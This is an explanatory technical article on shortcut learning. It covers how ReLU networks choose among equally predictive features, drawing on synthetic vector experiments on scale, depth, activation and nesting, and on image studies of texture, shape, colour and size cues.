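# Which of several equally predictive features a ReLU network comes to rely on, and what this explains about shortcut learning

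## What it means for a classifier to prefer one of two equally good features

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of several categories. An algorithm trains a neural network to do this by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs match the labels of a set of examples. Often more than one property of the inputs predicts those labels. When two properties predict them equally well, the examples don't determine which one the classifier should use, yet trained networks often rely mostly on one. Researchers studying this choice look at the scale of a property in the input, the space it takes up in an image, how simple it is to compute, the random initial weights, and the nonlinear parts of the network. The choice matters in practice because a network can score perfectly in development by relying on a property that stops predicting the label once conditions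 change.

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of single shapes in various colours and textures. In one version of the data, colour and shape always went together, so all the triangles might be red and all the trapezoids orange. A network can classify these images correctly by relying on colour, shape or a mixture of the two. Given an orange triangle, a network that relies on colour will classify it as a trapezoid and one that relies on shape will classify it as a triangle, and nothing in the training data makes either answer the right one.

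### Why test accuracy hides the choice

People usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out examples from the same source as the training data. In the case above, every held-out triangle is red too, so a pure colour rule and a pure shape rule give the same answer on every image, and more data of the same kind would not distinguish them.

Accuracy hardly helps to show which feature a classifier uses, even when the features are imperfect. Suppose there are two classes, and colour and shape each indicate the correct one for 90% of images. A rule based on colour and a rule based on shape will disagree on some images, and exactly one of them will be right on each, because there are only two classes. Each rule is right on half of these images, since both are right on 90% of images overall.

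*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point with pictures of stars and moons. In the training set, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three features are each enough to solve this task: shape, the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), and location. A small fully connected network classified new images of the same kind very accurately, but its accuracy dropped to chance once location no longer matched the category, so it had learned to use location.

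Testing a classifier on inputs where the two features point to opposite labels shows which rule it learned. These inputs, such as the orange triangle, are called incongruent probes. Each answer follows one feature and goes against the other, so the share of answers that follow each feature measures the preference. Congruent probes, where both features point to the same label, can't measure it because any sensible rule does well on them.

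### Features, predictivity, availability, reliance

A feature, which vision researchers often call a cue, is a property of the input that can vary and may predict the label, such as the colour of an object or one coordinate of a vector. Its predictivity is how often the feature alone gives the right training label. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) uses two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and numerical features whose signs indicate a class. Predictivity is then the probability that the sign matches the label, which is 0.5 for a useless feature and 1 for a perfect one.

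Availability is how easily a model can extract and use a feature, apart from how well the feature predicts the label. Hermann and colleagues fix availability in advance through the way they write each feature into the input. They vary its amplification, the factor by which they scale it, and its nesting, the number of nonlinear layers they pass it through first. If they instead defined availability by which feature the network ends up using, the finding that networks tend to rely on more available features would be true by definition.

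The core feature is the one people want the model to use. The shortcut feature is the easier one, which correlates with the label in training but fails elsewhere. Nothing in the data identifies which is which; as Geirhos and colleagues write in their review, the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

Reliance measures how far a trained model's decisions follow the shortcut rather than the core feature. Hermann and colleagues compute it on a grid of 900 probes that covers all combinations of the two feature values evenly:

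reliance = (2/n) · ( |Σ ŷ·sign(s)| − |Σ ŷ·sign(c)| )

Here n is the number of probes, ŷ the model's decision on a probe, and s and c the values of the shortcut and core feature. With decisions coded as 0 and 1, the reliance score runs from −1 (the model uses only the core feature) to +1 (it uses only the shortcut). If the model is right on all congruent probes and follows the shortcut on a share q of the incongruent ones, the score equals 2q − 1. Such a model scores 0.5 if it follows the shortcut on three out of four incongruent probes.

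Some reliance on a shortcut can be justified, because a less predictive feature may still carry information. Shortcut bias is therefore the model's reliance minus that of the statistically optimal classifier. When the two features are equally predictive and equally noisy, the optimal classifier weighs them equally, so its reliance on one over the other is zero and any such reliance in the model is bias.

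### Decodable, used, learned first

Three claims about a feature are easy to confuse: that someone could decode it from the network's internal units, that the network's decision depends on it, and that the network learned it early in training.

The first claim is that the feature can be decoded. To test this, researchers freeze the network, record the activity of its units on many inputs, and train a separate simple classifier, a decoder, to predict the feature from that activity. The decoder can succeed even if the network doesn't use the feature to compute its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. The input is three integers i, j and k, and three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output copies the second unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. A decoder recovers i + j perfectly from the first unit, but overwriting that unit with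 any other value would not change the output.

Trained image classifiers behave similarly. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on images in which the background always matched the bird. On test images with mixed backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 38.4%, but it was 94% when the same birds appeared against plain grey. So the network could recognize the birds, but the background overrode them. It may have learned to recognize birds from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which it had already been trained, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. These networks saw two-part images with an easy digit on top and a harder picture below, both perfectly predictive. Accuracy on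 the worst mismatched combination was 0% because the networks relied entirely on the digit, yet a decoder recovered the lower picture with high accuracy in two of the three datasets.

A network's output can also depend on units from which a feature is hard to decode. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in vision transformers that count objects, replacing the activity of some middle-layer units changes the answer, even though a decoder recovers little about the count from them.

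Hermann and Lampinen could decode colour perfectly even from the last convolutional layer of an untrained image network. After training on images in which colour and shape always agreed, colour was still almost perfectly decodable, but shape was much less so. This is consistent with the network relying on colour, but the experiment measured only decodability, so it does not establish how the network would classify the orange triangle. They did measure use on a different dataset, made of binary vectors, by testing the network on data in which one of the two features no longer predicted the label.

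The feature a network learns first need not be the one that determines its final predictions. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained small ReLU networks on strings of bits in which a complex core feature always gave the label and a simpler feature agreed with it in a fraction λ of cases. In their experiments with parities (whether a set of bits contains an odd number of −1s), the networks followed the simple feature first and the core feature later. Even at λ = 0.99, they eventually fitted the core feature perfectly, although the simple feature could still be decoded from the network.

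Here, though, the two features were not equally good, and the remaining 1% of examples still pushed the network to change. Qiu and colleagues calculate that once one part of a network has made the best possible use of the simple feature, the push towards the core feature shrinks to 4λ(1 − λ) times its normal size. This factor is 0.36 at λ = 0.9, about 0.04 at λ = 0.99, and zero at λ = 1. The calculation assumes an idealized split of the network into two parts, but it shows why it could matter so much which feature is learned first when both are perfect. The first may leave no error from which to learn the second.

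Learning a feature early also increases its share of the variation in a network's internal units, largely regardless of how much the network uses it. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report an easy and a hard feature through separate outputs, so that the two did not compete for one label. The networks reported both correctly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in their last hidden layer. Training the hard feature first reduced this difference but did not eliminate it.

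### A small network and how it learns

The simplest network in which these questions arise has two layers and ReLU activations:

h(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ), with σ(u) = max(0, u)

Each of the m hidden units takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant (the bias), and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies the units' outputs by the output weights a₁ to aₘ, adds them up, and classifies the input by the sign of the total.

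Let x₁ be colour and x₂ shape, each coded as +1 or −1 and always equal in training. Two hidden units without bias terms can implement any of three rules. The colour rule is σ(x₁) − σ(−x₁), which equals x₁. The shape rule is the same with x₂ in place of x₁. The mixed rule is ½σ(x₁ + x₂) − ½σ(−x₁ − x₂).

| Colour, shape | Colour rule | Shape rule | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 (training) | +1 | +1 | +1 |
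| −1, −1 (training) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1, −1 (incongruent probe) | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| −1, +1 (incongruent probe) | −1 | +1 | 0 |

All three fit the training data exactly. Which of them a network ends up near depends on how training searches among the weights.

Gradient descent starts from small random weights and repeatedly moves them a little in the direction that most reduces the loss, which measures the error on the training examples. For example, a model with a single weight v and output v·x could be trained on one example with input x = 1 and target y = 1. The squared loss (v − 1)² has slope −2 at v = 0, so one step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves v from 0 to 0.2.

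The choice of loss determines when training stops pushing the network's output to change. Squared loss, (h(x) − y)², is zero when the output equals the label and grows again if the output overshoots. Cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is log(1 + e^(−y·h(x))), depends only on the margin y·h(x), the amount by which the output is on the correct side of the decision boundary. For a label of +1, an output of 3 gives a squared loss of 4 but a cross-entropy loss of about 0.05. Cross-entropy never reaches zero, so a larger margin always reduces it. However, its gradient with respect to the output shrinks quickly, from a magnitude of 0.5 at margin 0 to below 0.01 at margin 5. Geirhos and colleagues note in their review that cross-entropy encourages networks to stop learning once they have found a simple predictor.

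Theorists study two regimes of training. In the kernel regime, the network is very wide and its hidden units' weights hardly change, so it acts as a fixed kernel method. It classifies a new input by its similarity to the training examples, using a similarity function called the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which the architecture sets before training begins. The orange triangle's label then depends on whether it is more similar under this kernel to red triangles or to orange trapezoids. In the feature-learning regime, the hidden units' weights change direction during training, and a unit that began with similar weights on colour and shape may end up responding to colour alone. Qiu and colleagues saw something like this in networks of 100 hidden units, where the units separated into one group with large weights on the simple feature's inputs and another with large weights on the core feature's.

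### Texture, shape and the origin of the question

Interest in such preferences grew out of *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018). In its experiments, people and convolutional networks (CNNs) named the object in altered photographs that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either cue, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard network trained on ImageNet, chose it 22.1% of the time. The same architecture reached 81% after training on a version of ImageNet in which random painting styles had replaced the original textures, so the architecture alone did not determine the preference. Two years later the review of shortcut learning grouped this result with others, such as networks that failed to recognize cows away from grass and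 a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital from a metal token on the X-ray.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the cat with elephant skin shows. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, they point out that the blended images also spread the texture over the background, so it covers more area than the shape. They instead removed one cue at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, but only 28% when they destroyed local shape by cutting the image into a six-by-six grid and shuffling the pieces. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, since the 2018 definition of texture could include small local shapes. The two tests also measure different things. A network that uses two redundant cues may lose little accuracy when either is removed, so only a test that puts the cues in conflict can show which one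 determines its answer.

Conflict scores don't measure how well a network recognizes either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) observe in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network whose answers match the shape 8% of the time and the texture 2% of the time gets the same shape score as one whose answers match them 80% and 20% of the time.

Nobody knows how well texture and shape each predict the labels in ImageNet. If texture predicts them better, a classifier's preference for it needs no further explanation.

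### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments on synthetic data remove that doubt. The experimenter makes the two features equally predictive, changes the scale or complexity of one, and attributes any shift in reliance to that change, but the inputs are far simpler than photographs. Generated images with several cues allow the same control and extend the experiments to convolutional networks, although it is hard to match the cues in properties other than predictivity. Mathematical analysis can explain why a preference arises and under exactly which conditions, but the theorems cover linear models, very wide networks or idealized training, and whether they hold beyond those cases has to be tested empirically. To isolate the ReLU's contribution, researchers change the activation function while keeping the data and initial weights fixed. Experiments on natural images test whether these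 effects matter in practice. The experimenter can control how often background and object agree by choosing the training pictures, but has to infer availability from the part of the network's reliance that predictivity doesn't explain.

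## Experiments on synthetic vectors: scale, depth and activation

Hermann and colleagues tested whether a feature's scale affects how much a network relies on it by generating inputs in which they could set scale and predictivity separately. Each input is a vector of 100 numbers that contains only two features.

### The recipe for the data

Each example begins with a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers called latents: z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each latent follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is +μ when the label is +1 and −μ when the label is −1, so the sign of the latent usually matches the label. The probability of a match is the feature's predictivity:

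ρ = ½ · (1 + erf(μ/√2))

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. The experimenter picks the predictivity ρ and solves for μ. A predictivity of 0.9 requires μ to be about 1.28, 0.85 requires about 1.04, and a useless feature has a μ of 0.

Within each class, the two latents have a correlation of 0.6, so they tend to point to the wrong class on the same examples, and the second feature adds little to the first. When both have a predictivity of 0.9, the best possible classifier is right on 92.4% of examples, compared with 90% for one that uses only a single feature. A network therefore loses very little accuracy by ignoring one of them. The paper doesn't report the 92.4%, but it follows from how the data are generated.

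The next step writes the latents into the input:

x = α_s·z_s·w_s + α_c·z_c·w_c

The vectors w_s and w_c have length 1 and point in random directions in the 100-dimensional space, so they are nearly perpendicular. The factors α_s and α_c are the amplifications. For example, if the latents are 1.5 and 0.9 and the amplifications are 32 and 1, the input is 48w_s + 0.9w_c.

Amplification multiplies a latent's noise along with its signal, so it leaves predictivity unchanged. The input contains no other noise, and both latents can be recovered exactly from it at any ratio of the two scales. A small feature in a photograph may be hard to use because noise obscures it, but that can't happen here. The statistically optimal classifier makes the same decisions at every ratio, so if a network's reliance changes with the ratio, the cause is the way it learns.

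Amplification is meant to cover redundancy as well as magnitude. Copying a latent into four coordinates produces a vector of the same length as doubling it in one coordinate. Gaussian initial weights and plain gradient descent favor no input direction, so the two changes have the same effect on average.

### Scoring a trained network

The probes form a 30 × 30 grid, with z_s and z_c each taking 30 evenly spaced values from −3μ to +3μ. The reliance score compares the sum of ŷ·sign(z_s) over these probes with the sum of ŷ·sign(z_c). Only probes that the network assigns to the positive class contribute, because the decision ŷ is 0 for the others. A network that uses only the shortcut assigns the 450 probes with positive z_s to the positive class, so the first sum is 450. The second sum is 0 because z_c is positive on half of those probes and negative on the other half. The score is therefore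 (2/900) · 450 = 1.

Most networks fall between the extremes. Suppose the features are equally predictive and the network answers "positive" whenever r·z_s + z_c is above zero, with r at least 1. On an incongruent probe, the network follows the core feature only if z_c is more than r times as large as z_s in absolute value. This holds for a share 1/(2r) of the incongruent part of the grid. The network follows the shortcut on the rest, so its reliance is 1 − 1/r, which is 0.5 when r is 2 and 0.75 when r is 4. This example is calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper's results, and it ignores small rounding effects from the grid spacing.

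To compute the shortcut bias, Hermann and colleagues find the optimal classifier with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a standard method for drawing the best straight boundary between two Gaussian classes of the same shape. The shortcut bias equals the reliance when the features are equally predictive.

Reliance and shortcut bias differ once the shortcut is less predictive than the core feature. With a correlation of 0.6, the optimal weights on the shortcut and core latents are proportional to μ_s − 0.6μ_c and μ_c − 0.6μ_s. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85 and the core feature's is 0.9, the weights are 0.27 and 0.66, and the optimal classifier's reliance on the probe grid is about −0.67. A network that followed both features equally often would then have a reliance of 0 and a shortcut bias of 0.67. A positive bias therefore means that the network uses the shortcut more than the optimal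 classifier does, but not necessarily more than it uses the core feature. Showing the latter requires the reliance itself, which the paper's supplement plots separately. Since reliance can reach 1, the bias could be as high as 1.67 in this setting, although the paper gives its range as −1 to +1.

### Scale against predictivity

Hermann and colleagues trained networks of depth 8 with 128 ReLU units per layer, except when they varied the architecture. They used 3,200 examples for training and another 1,000 for validation. They minimized squared loss by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each update from a small batch of examples. The batch size was 64, the learning rate was 0.01, and training lasted 100 epochs, or passes through the data. The core feature's predictivity was always 0.9. The results are averages over 10 runs, or 3 for nesting.

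| What varied | Network | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale ratio and shortcut predictivity | Depth 8, width 128, ReLU | Shortcut amplified | Bias towards the amplified feature, even when it is less predictive |
| Depth and width | ReLU | Scale ratio 64, shortcut predictivity 0.85 | Bias grows with depth |
| Activation function | Depth 2, width 128 | Scale ratio 32, equal predictivity | ReLU and tanh more biased than linear |
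| Activation, scale ratio and shortcut predictivity | One hidden layer | Shortcut amplified | Linear relatively unbiased, ReLU and tanh biased |
| Nesting of the core feature and shortcut predictivity | Depth 8, width 128, ReLU | Equal amplification | Bias towards the less nested feature |

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks relied more on the amplified one. This is the cleanest result of the series, because the optimal classifier weighs the two features equally. Hermann and colleagues also found that, with enough amplification, the networks could prefer the amplified feature even when it was less predictive. They repeated the experiment with correlations of 0.4 and 0.8 between the latents, instead of 0.6, and report that the result held.

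The size of the effects is harder to judge because the paper shows nearly all of them as coloured grids without numbers. The only printed value is a shortcut bias of 0.53, for a single trained network shown as an example. With matched features, a straight boundary with that bias would weight the shortcut a little over twice as heavily as the core feature. If the shortcut's predictivity were 0.85, the same bias would put the reliance at about −0.14, so the network would still lean slightly towards the core feature. A moderate bias score can therefore reflect quite different behaviour, depending on where the optimum lies.

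### Depth

Bias increased with the number of layers when the scale ratio was fixed at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85. Hermann and colleagues also varied the width, but they state a conclusion only for depth.

*DeNetDM* (2024) reports a similar effect in fully connected networks of depth 3, 4 and 5, using images of digits whose colour was correlated with their identity. Before any training, a linear decoder recovered both properties less well from the deeper networks, and its performance fell faster for identity than for colour. The paper connects this to rank, roughly the number of independent directions a feature takes up. It argues that when two attributes fit the training data equally well, a deeper network is more likely to learn the one of lower rank, while a shallower network learns as much of both as possible.

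However, rank cannot explain the depth effect in the vector experiments. Each latent lies along a single direction, so the two features have the same rank and differ only in scale and predictivity. Both papers find that depth strengthens a network's bias toward features with a certain advantage, but the advantage differs between the papers, and the cause may differ too.

### Linear, ReLU and tanh units

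A linear network has hidden layers but no activation function, so its output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Hermann and colleagues compared linear networks with ReLU networks and with networks of tanh units, which map any number to between −1 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, using the same data and initial weights. When the features were equally predictive and the scale ratio was 32, the ReLU and tanh networks were both more biased than the linear ones. A single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a bias, whereas linear networks were relatively unbiased.

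The task does not require a nonlinearity, because the optimal boundary is a straight line. All three kinds of network can produce or closely approximate that line, so the nonlinear networks' bias does not come from an inability to represent a better solution. The bias is also not specific to ReLU, since it appears with tanh units, which are smooth and do not output zero for all negative inputs. A theorem in the same paper shows that very wide two-layer networks are biased toward the more available feature with ReLU units but not with linear ones.

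The comparison is less controlled than it looks, because ReLU and linear networks with the same initial weights start with signals of different sizes. The experiments used the Glorot rule, which scales random weights so that signals neither grow nor shrink much in a linear network. A ReLU layer sets negative values to zero, which roughly halves the mean square of the signal. After eight such layers, the mean square is about 1/256 of its original value. The ReLU networks therefore begin with smaller outputs and gradients than linear networks with the same weights, and the difference grows with depth. If training builds up the amplified feature first, a network that is at an earlier stage of learning will look more biased. The paper doesn't test whether this explains the results of either the depth experiment or the comparison of activation functions.

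### Nesting

Availability depends on nesting depth as well as scale. In the nesting experiment, both features had an amplification of 0.1, but the core feature passed through a random network before entering the input. Each layer of that network rotates the vector at random and applies tanh(100u) to every coordinate. The layers preserve the latent in full, but recovering it means undoing all of them. The shortcut had a nesting of zero, which according to the main text leaves a feature unchanged, though the appendix describes even the shortcut as nonlinear.

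The trained networks preferred the less nested feature. For this experiment, Hermann and colleagues fitted the optimal classifier directly to the latents, because a linear boundary in latent space no longer corresponds to a linear boundary in input space.

Nesting seems to affect a feature's availability separately from scale. The factor of 100 inside the tanh pushes most coordinates close to −1 or 1 after a layer or two, so the nested core feature enters the input as a vector of length close to 10. By a rough calculation, the shortcut's vector is at most that long under either description of zero nesting, so the networks preferred the shallow feature without any advantage in length. But nesting changes several things together, including how many directions the feature occupies and how smoothly it varies with the latent, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

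### Training length and the amount of data

Every network in these experiments trained for 100 epochs, or 5,000 updates with 3,200 examples in batches of 64. Hermann and colleagues plot training and validation accuracy but don't report whether the decision boundary was still moving when training stopped. A network can ignore one of two matched features and lose only 2.4 percentage points of accuracy, so accuracy could level off while the network's reliance on each feature is still changing.

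In a linear model trained by gradient descent, the weight on a feature grows at a rate proportional to the square of the feature's scale, so if one feature's scale is 32 times another's, its weight grows about a thousand times faster. Hermann and colleagues describe the amplifications by their ratio, on the grounds that only the ratio matters. That is true of the optimal classifier, but when a network has a fixed learning rate and number of updates, the absolute scale matters too, because halving both features would slow the learning of both. The experiments show which feature dominates after this amount of training, but not whether the preference is permanent.

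There is some evidence that longer training can reverse a preference for a shortcut under the right conditions. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026), a preprint, describes networks trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The experiments varied how closely a shortcut agreed with the label and the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero throughout training. At a shortcut correlation of 0.95, networks with weak weight decay kept relying on the shortcut while their weights kept growing. Under intermediate weight decay, the weights grew and then shrank, and accuracy on clean images reached about 58%. Very strong weight decay prevented learning. When the shortcut predicted the label perfectly, accuracy on clean images stayed at 10.2%, about what guessing would give. So time and weight decay helped only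 where some examples contradicted the shortcut. The vector data contain many such examples, but the description of the default training procedure mentions no weight decay.

The number of training examples may matter as much. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) uses the same definitions of predictivity and availability but builds the features from parities. Each feature is a block of bits, about half of which determine a parity while the rest are distractors. Features with longer blocks are less available. In one experiment, the inputs contained two features, one with 8 bits and a predictivity of 0.85, and the other with 6 to 12 bits and a predictivity between 0.5 and 1. With 80,000 or more training examples, ReLU networks and transformers (the architecture behind large language models) learned to use the more predictive feature in every case.

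This does not refute the finding that availability can override predictivity. Parity blocks differ in complexity rather than scale, and Paren arranged the data so that the weaker feature is wrong on every example where the stronger one is wrong, which means the weaker one adds no information. Paren also used a different optimizer. But the result suggests that some preferences for an available feature reflect a shortage of data, and 3,200 examples is not many.

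Paren showed the effect of such a shortage in a harder version of the task, which combined five weak features, each with a predictivity of 0.6, with one perfect feature. Given 8,000 examples, both architectures reached about 99.9% training accuracy but struggled to use the perfect feature once it had 10 or more bits. When the weak features were as short as 2 bits, the difficulty began only when the perfect feature had 14. The networks had enough capacity to fit the examples some other way, after which almost no error remained to push them towards the perfect feature. Drawing fresh examples for every batch improved the ReLU networks in every setting, but it often made the transformers worse because they failed to fit the data at all within the training budget.

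### Other choices the experiments held fixed

Hermann and colleagues used squared loss for all the vector experiments. In *Don’t blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) find that shortcut learning also occurs with logarithmic losses such as cross-entropy, even when the core feature determines the label and the shortcut adds no information. Squared loss alone is therefore unlikely to be responsible, but this doesn't show that scale, depth and activation would have the same effects under both losses.

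The choice of optimizer is a bigger concern, because a bias measured only under SGD may not carry over to networks trained with Adam, a widely used method that adapts the step size for each weight separately. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) proves that, on a synthetic task made of Gaussian clusters, two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent learn a linear predictor, while the same networks trained with Adam learn a nonlinear one that is closer to the optimal classifier. The two-latent recipe differs from this task in that its optimal boundary is straight, but the optimizer may still affect which solution a network finds. The learning rate may matter in a similar way, as claimed in the title of *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025).

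Initialization is another candidate. Wang (2026), in *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, changes the relative size of each hidden unit's input and output weights without changing the unit's initial contribution. For example, doubling a ReLU unit's input weights and halving its output weights leaves its function unchanged. Two networks that differ only in this scale start with identical predictions and can end with identical predictions, even though all units share the learned feature in one network and a single unit carries it in the other. When two features compete, the scale also affects which units learn which feature. The vector experiments all used the Glorot rule, so they test only one setting of this scale.

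The recipe also leaves out a common source of shortcuts in practice, namely groups of very different sizes. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, study data in which most examples belong to large clusters where the shortcut holds and a few belong to small clusters where it fails. In this setting even a linear network favours the shortcut. If the cluster centres are perpendicular and all clusters have the same variance σ², the trained network's weight on the direction of a cluster has size

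π·m / (σ² + π·m²)

where π is the cluster's share of the data and m the distance of its centre from the origin. Take m = 1, a large cluster with 45% of the data and a small one with 5%. For σ² = 0.25 the weights are 0.64 and 0.17, a ratio of almost four to one. For σ² = 0.0025 they are 0.99 and 0.95. The imbalance therefore matters only when the clusters are spread out, and Lim and colleagues saw the same pattern in the decision boundary of a two-layer ReLU network trained on four clusters in a plane.

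These results are consistent with the finding that linear networks are relatively unbiased towards an amplified feature, because group size and amplification are different advantages. But that finding doesn't extend to group size, which can still bias a linear network.

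## Experiments on images with several equally predictive cues

An experimenter can set the scale of a feature in a vector with a single number, but shape, texture and colour have no such number. They spread over many pixels, appear in different places in different images, and take different amounts of computation to recognize. Researchers have therefore generated images in which several cues predict the label equally well, to find out which property of a cue matters the way scale does in vectors.

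### Size in the image

In images, the closest counterpart of a feature's scale is the number of pixels it covers. Hermann and colleagues adapted their two-latent recipe to images of 224 × 224 pixels, each with a circle and a square in random positions. The shortcut latent sets the circle's colour, and the core latent sets the square's. The circle's area ranges from 400 to 2,000 pixels, while the square's is fixed. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network with 18 layers, from random weights with squared loss and the Adam optimizer.

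When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the networks' shortcut bias grew with the relative size of the circle. At a size ratio of 4, the networks were biased towards the circle even when it was less predictive than the square. Each object's colour depends on one latent only, so a few pixels are enough to read it and a larger patch adds no information. The vector experiments used only SGD, which left open whether the bias towards the more available feature depends on the optimiser. The bias appears under Adam too, at least in this network.

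These size ratios are much smaller than the scale ratios of 32 and 64 in the vector experiments, and they are smaller still when measured by vector length. A patch with four times as many pixels, all changed by the same amount, is a vector only twice as long. But ResNet-18 averages its last feature maps over the whole picture before it classifies. A unit that responds to the circle's colour wherever it occurs contributes to that average in proportion to the circle's area, so the ratio there is again 4. Convolutional networks may therefore be more sensitive to size than fully connected ones, though the experiment didn't compare the two.

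Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, had already found an effect of size with more kinds of cue. They used three shapes, three textures and four colours, each colour filling a disc. Each class paired two of these features on a black background, such as a blue disc and a plus sign. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine training sets of five classes, with every feature occurring once in each set, and trained a ResNet-18 on 300 pictures per class. They tested the networks on all 45 pairs. If a plus sign and a blue disc belonged to different classes in a training set, the network's classification of a picture with both shows which feature it relies on.

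Preference for a cue rose with the number of pixels it covered. In one version of the data, one colour, one shape and one texture were large, and another of each was small. When Wolff and Wolff swapped the sizes of the two groups, the preferences reversed. They found no preference for colour, shape or texture as such once the sizes matched.

Wolff and Wolff also varied the blue disc while holding all sizes constant. Preference for it fell roughly linearly as they added random variation to its hue, moved its hue towards that of the green disc, or left it out of more of its class's pictures. They group all three changes under noise and summarize preference as signal minus noise. That expression has no units or weights, so it lists influences without predicting a number. It also mixes predictivity with availability. Leaving the disc out makes it less predictive of the class, so any sensible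 classifier would use it less. Moving a fixed blue towards a fixed green leaves the disc just as predictive, because the two colours remain distinguishable until they coincide.

A larger feature can win because training gave it more weight or simply because it drives the same units harder in the test picture. Wolff and Wolff point out that enlarging a feature only in the test pictures is enough to shift the measured preference. In their tests on photographs with conflicting shape and texture, such as the cat with elephant skin, an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 chose the shape in 21.4% of the answers that matched either cue. This figure rose to 66.3% when they painted the background white, so that the texture remained only on the object, and to 87.7% when they also shrank the object to half its size.

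The network was the same each time, so the original 21.4% depended heavily on the test pictures. Wolff and Wolff explain the effect of shrinking by noting that halving an object's width halves the length of its outline but leaves only a quarter of its textured surface. However, the share of pictures that the network assigned to either cue fell from 66.3% with the white background to 57.1% at half size and 42.7% at quarter size, so the last figures describe a smaller and perhaps unusual set of answers.

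The result for the circle and the square is ambiguous in the same way. Hermann and colleagues used the same size ratio in training and in the probes, so their result reflects both what the network learned and how strongly each object affects its output at test time. Training at one ratio and probing at another would separate the two.

### What an untrained network already makes easy to read

The features Hermann and Lampinen compared belonged to a single object, so enlarging one also enlarged the other. Their data set has 100,000 pictures, covering every combination of ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours at varying positions and angles. From these they drew training sets of 4,900 pictures with seven values per feature. In some sets, two features were perfectly correlated and either one was enough to predict the label.

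Hermann and Lampinen trained linear decoders on the upper layers of two convolutional networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, before and after training the networks. In the untrained networks, colour was easiest to decode, then shape, then texture. After training on images in which two features predicted the label equally well, colour was still easier to decode than shape, and shape easier than texture, in both architectures. They did not pair colour with texture.

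Training could also make the less favoured feature harder to decode. When shape and colour both predicted every label, shape was less decodable from two of AlexNet's layers after training than it had been from the random weights. The same happened to texture in the last convolutional layer when it competed with shape. Training therefore reduced access to information that the untrained network had happened to preserve, which goes further than leaving a redundant feature unlearned.

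How well a feature's decodability indicates that a network uses it depends on the feature. Hermann and Lampinen measured both decodability and use with binary vectors in which 16 bits held a feature that a linear layer can extract and another 16 held one that requires an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They could decode the easy feature fairly well even when it predicted nothing, but could decode the hard one reliably only when the network relied on it. By analogy, high decodability of colour after training is weak evidence that a network uses colour, while a drop in the decodability of shape is better evidence that it doesn't use shape.

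In the same experiment, the networks relied more on the easy feature, with a predictivity of 0.8, than on the hard feature, with a predictivity of 0.9. The easy feature was also more decodable before training. But the networks were trained on only 256 examples, and more data might have changed how much they relied on each feature, as it did in Paren's parity experiments.

Early decodability may matter because if a linear decoder can read a feature from the last hidden layer, the network can use that feature by changing only its output weights. A feature that is not yet readable requires changes to the hidden layers first, and the error may be gone before those changes are made. But the image experiments show only that two rankings of three features match, and colour, shape and texture differ in many other ways.

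### How many settings of the weights follow each cue

In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) measured directly which cues networks use, and tested more cues at once. They added colour to dSprites, a collection of 64 × 64 pictures of simple objects on black. In the training set, colour, shape, scale and orientation all varied together over three classes. The test pictures contained every combination of the four. Scimeca and colleagues scored each network's answers against each cue separately. A network that follows only colour scores 100% against colour and 33.3%, which is chance, against each of the other three.

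Scimeca and colleagues trained a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers, a 20-layer ResNet, and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. All three followed colour almost perfectly. The fully connected network and the transformer were at chance on the other cues, while the ResNet also picked up some scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers made colour vary independently of the label, scale became the dominant cue. They repeated each experiment with ten random initializations and the ranking hardly changed, so the initialization did not determine which cue dominated when the preference was this strong.

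On photographs of faces, with two classes per cue, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. No network relied completely on any one of these cues, even though every network classified ordinary test pictures almost perfectly. Scimeca and colleagues infer that the faces contained another useful cue that nobody had labelled. Generated images are less likely to contain such a cue.

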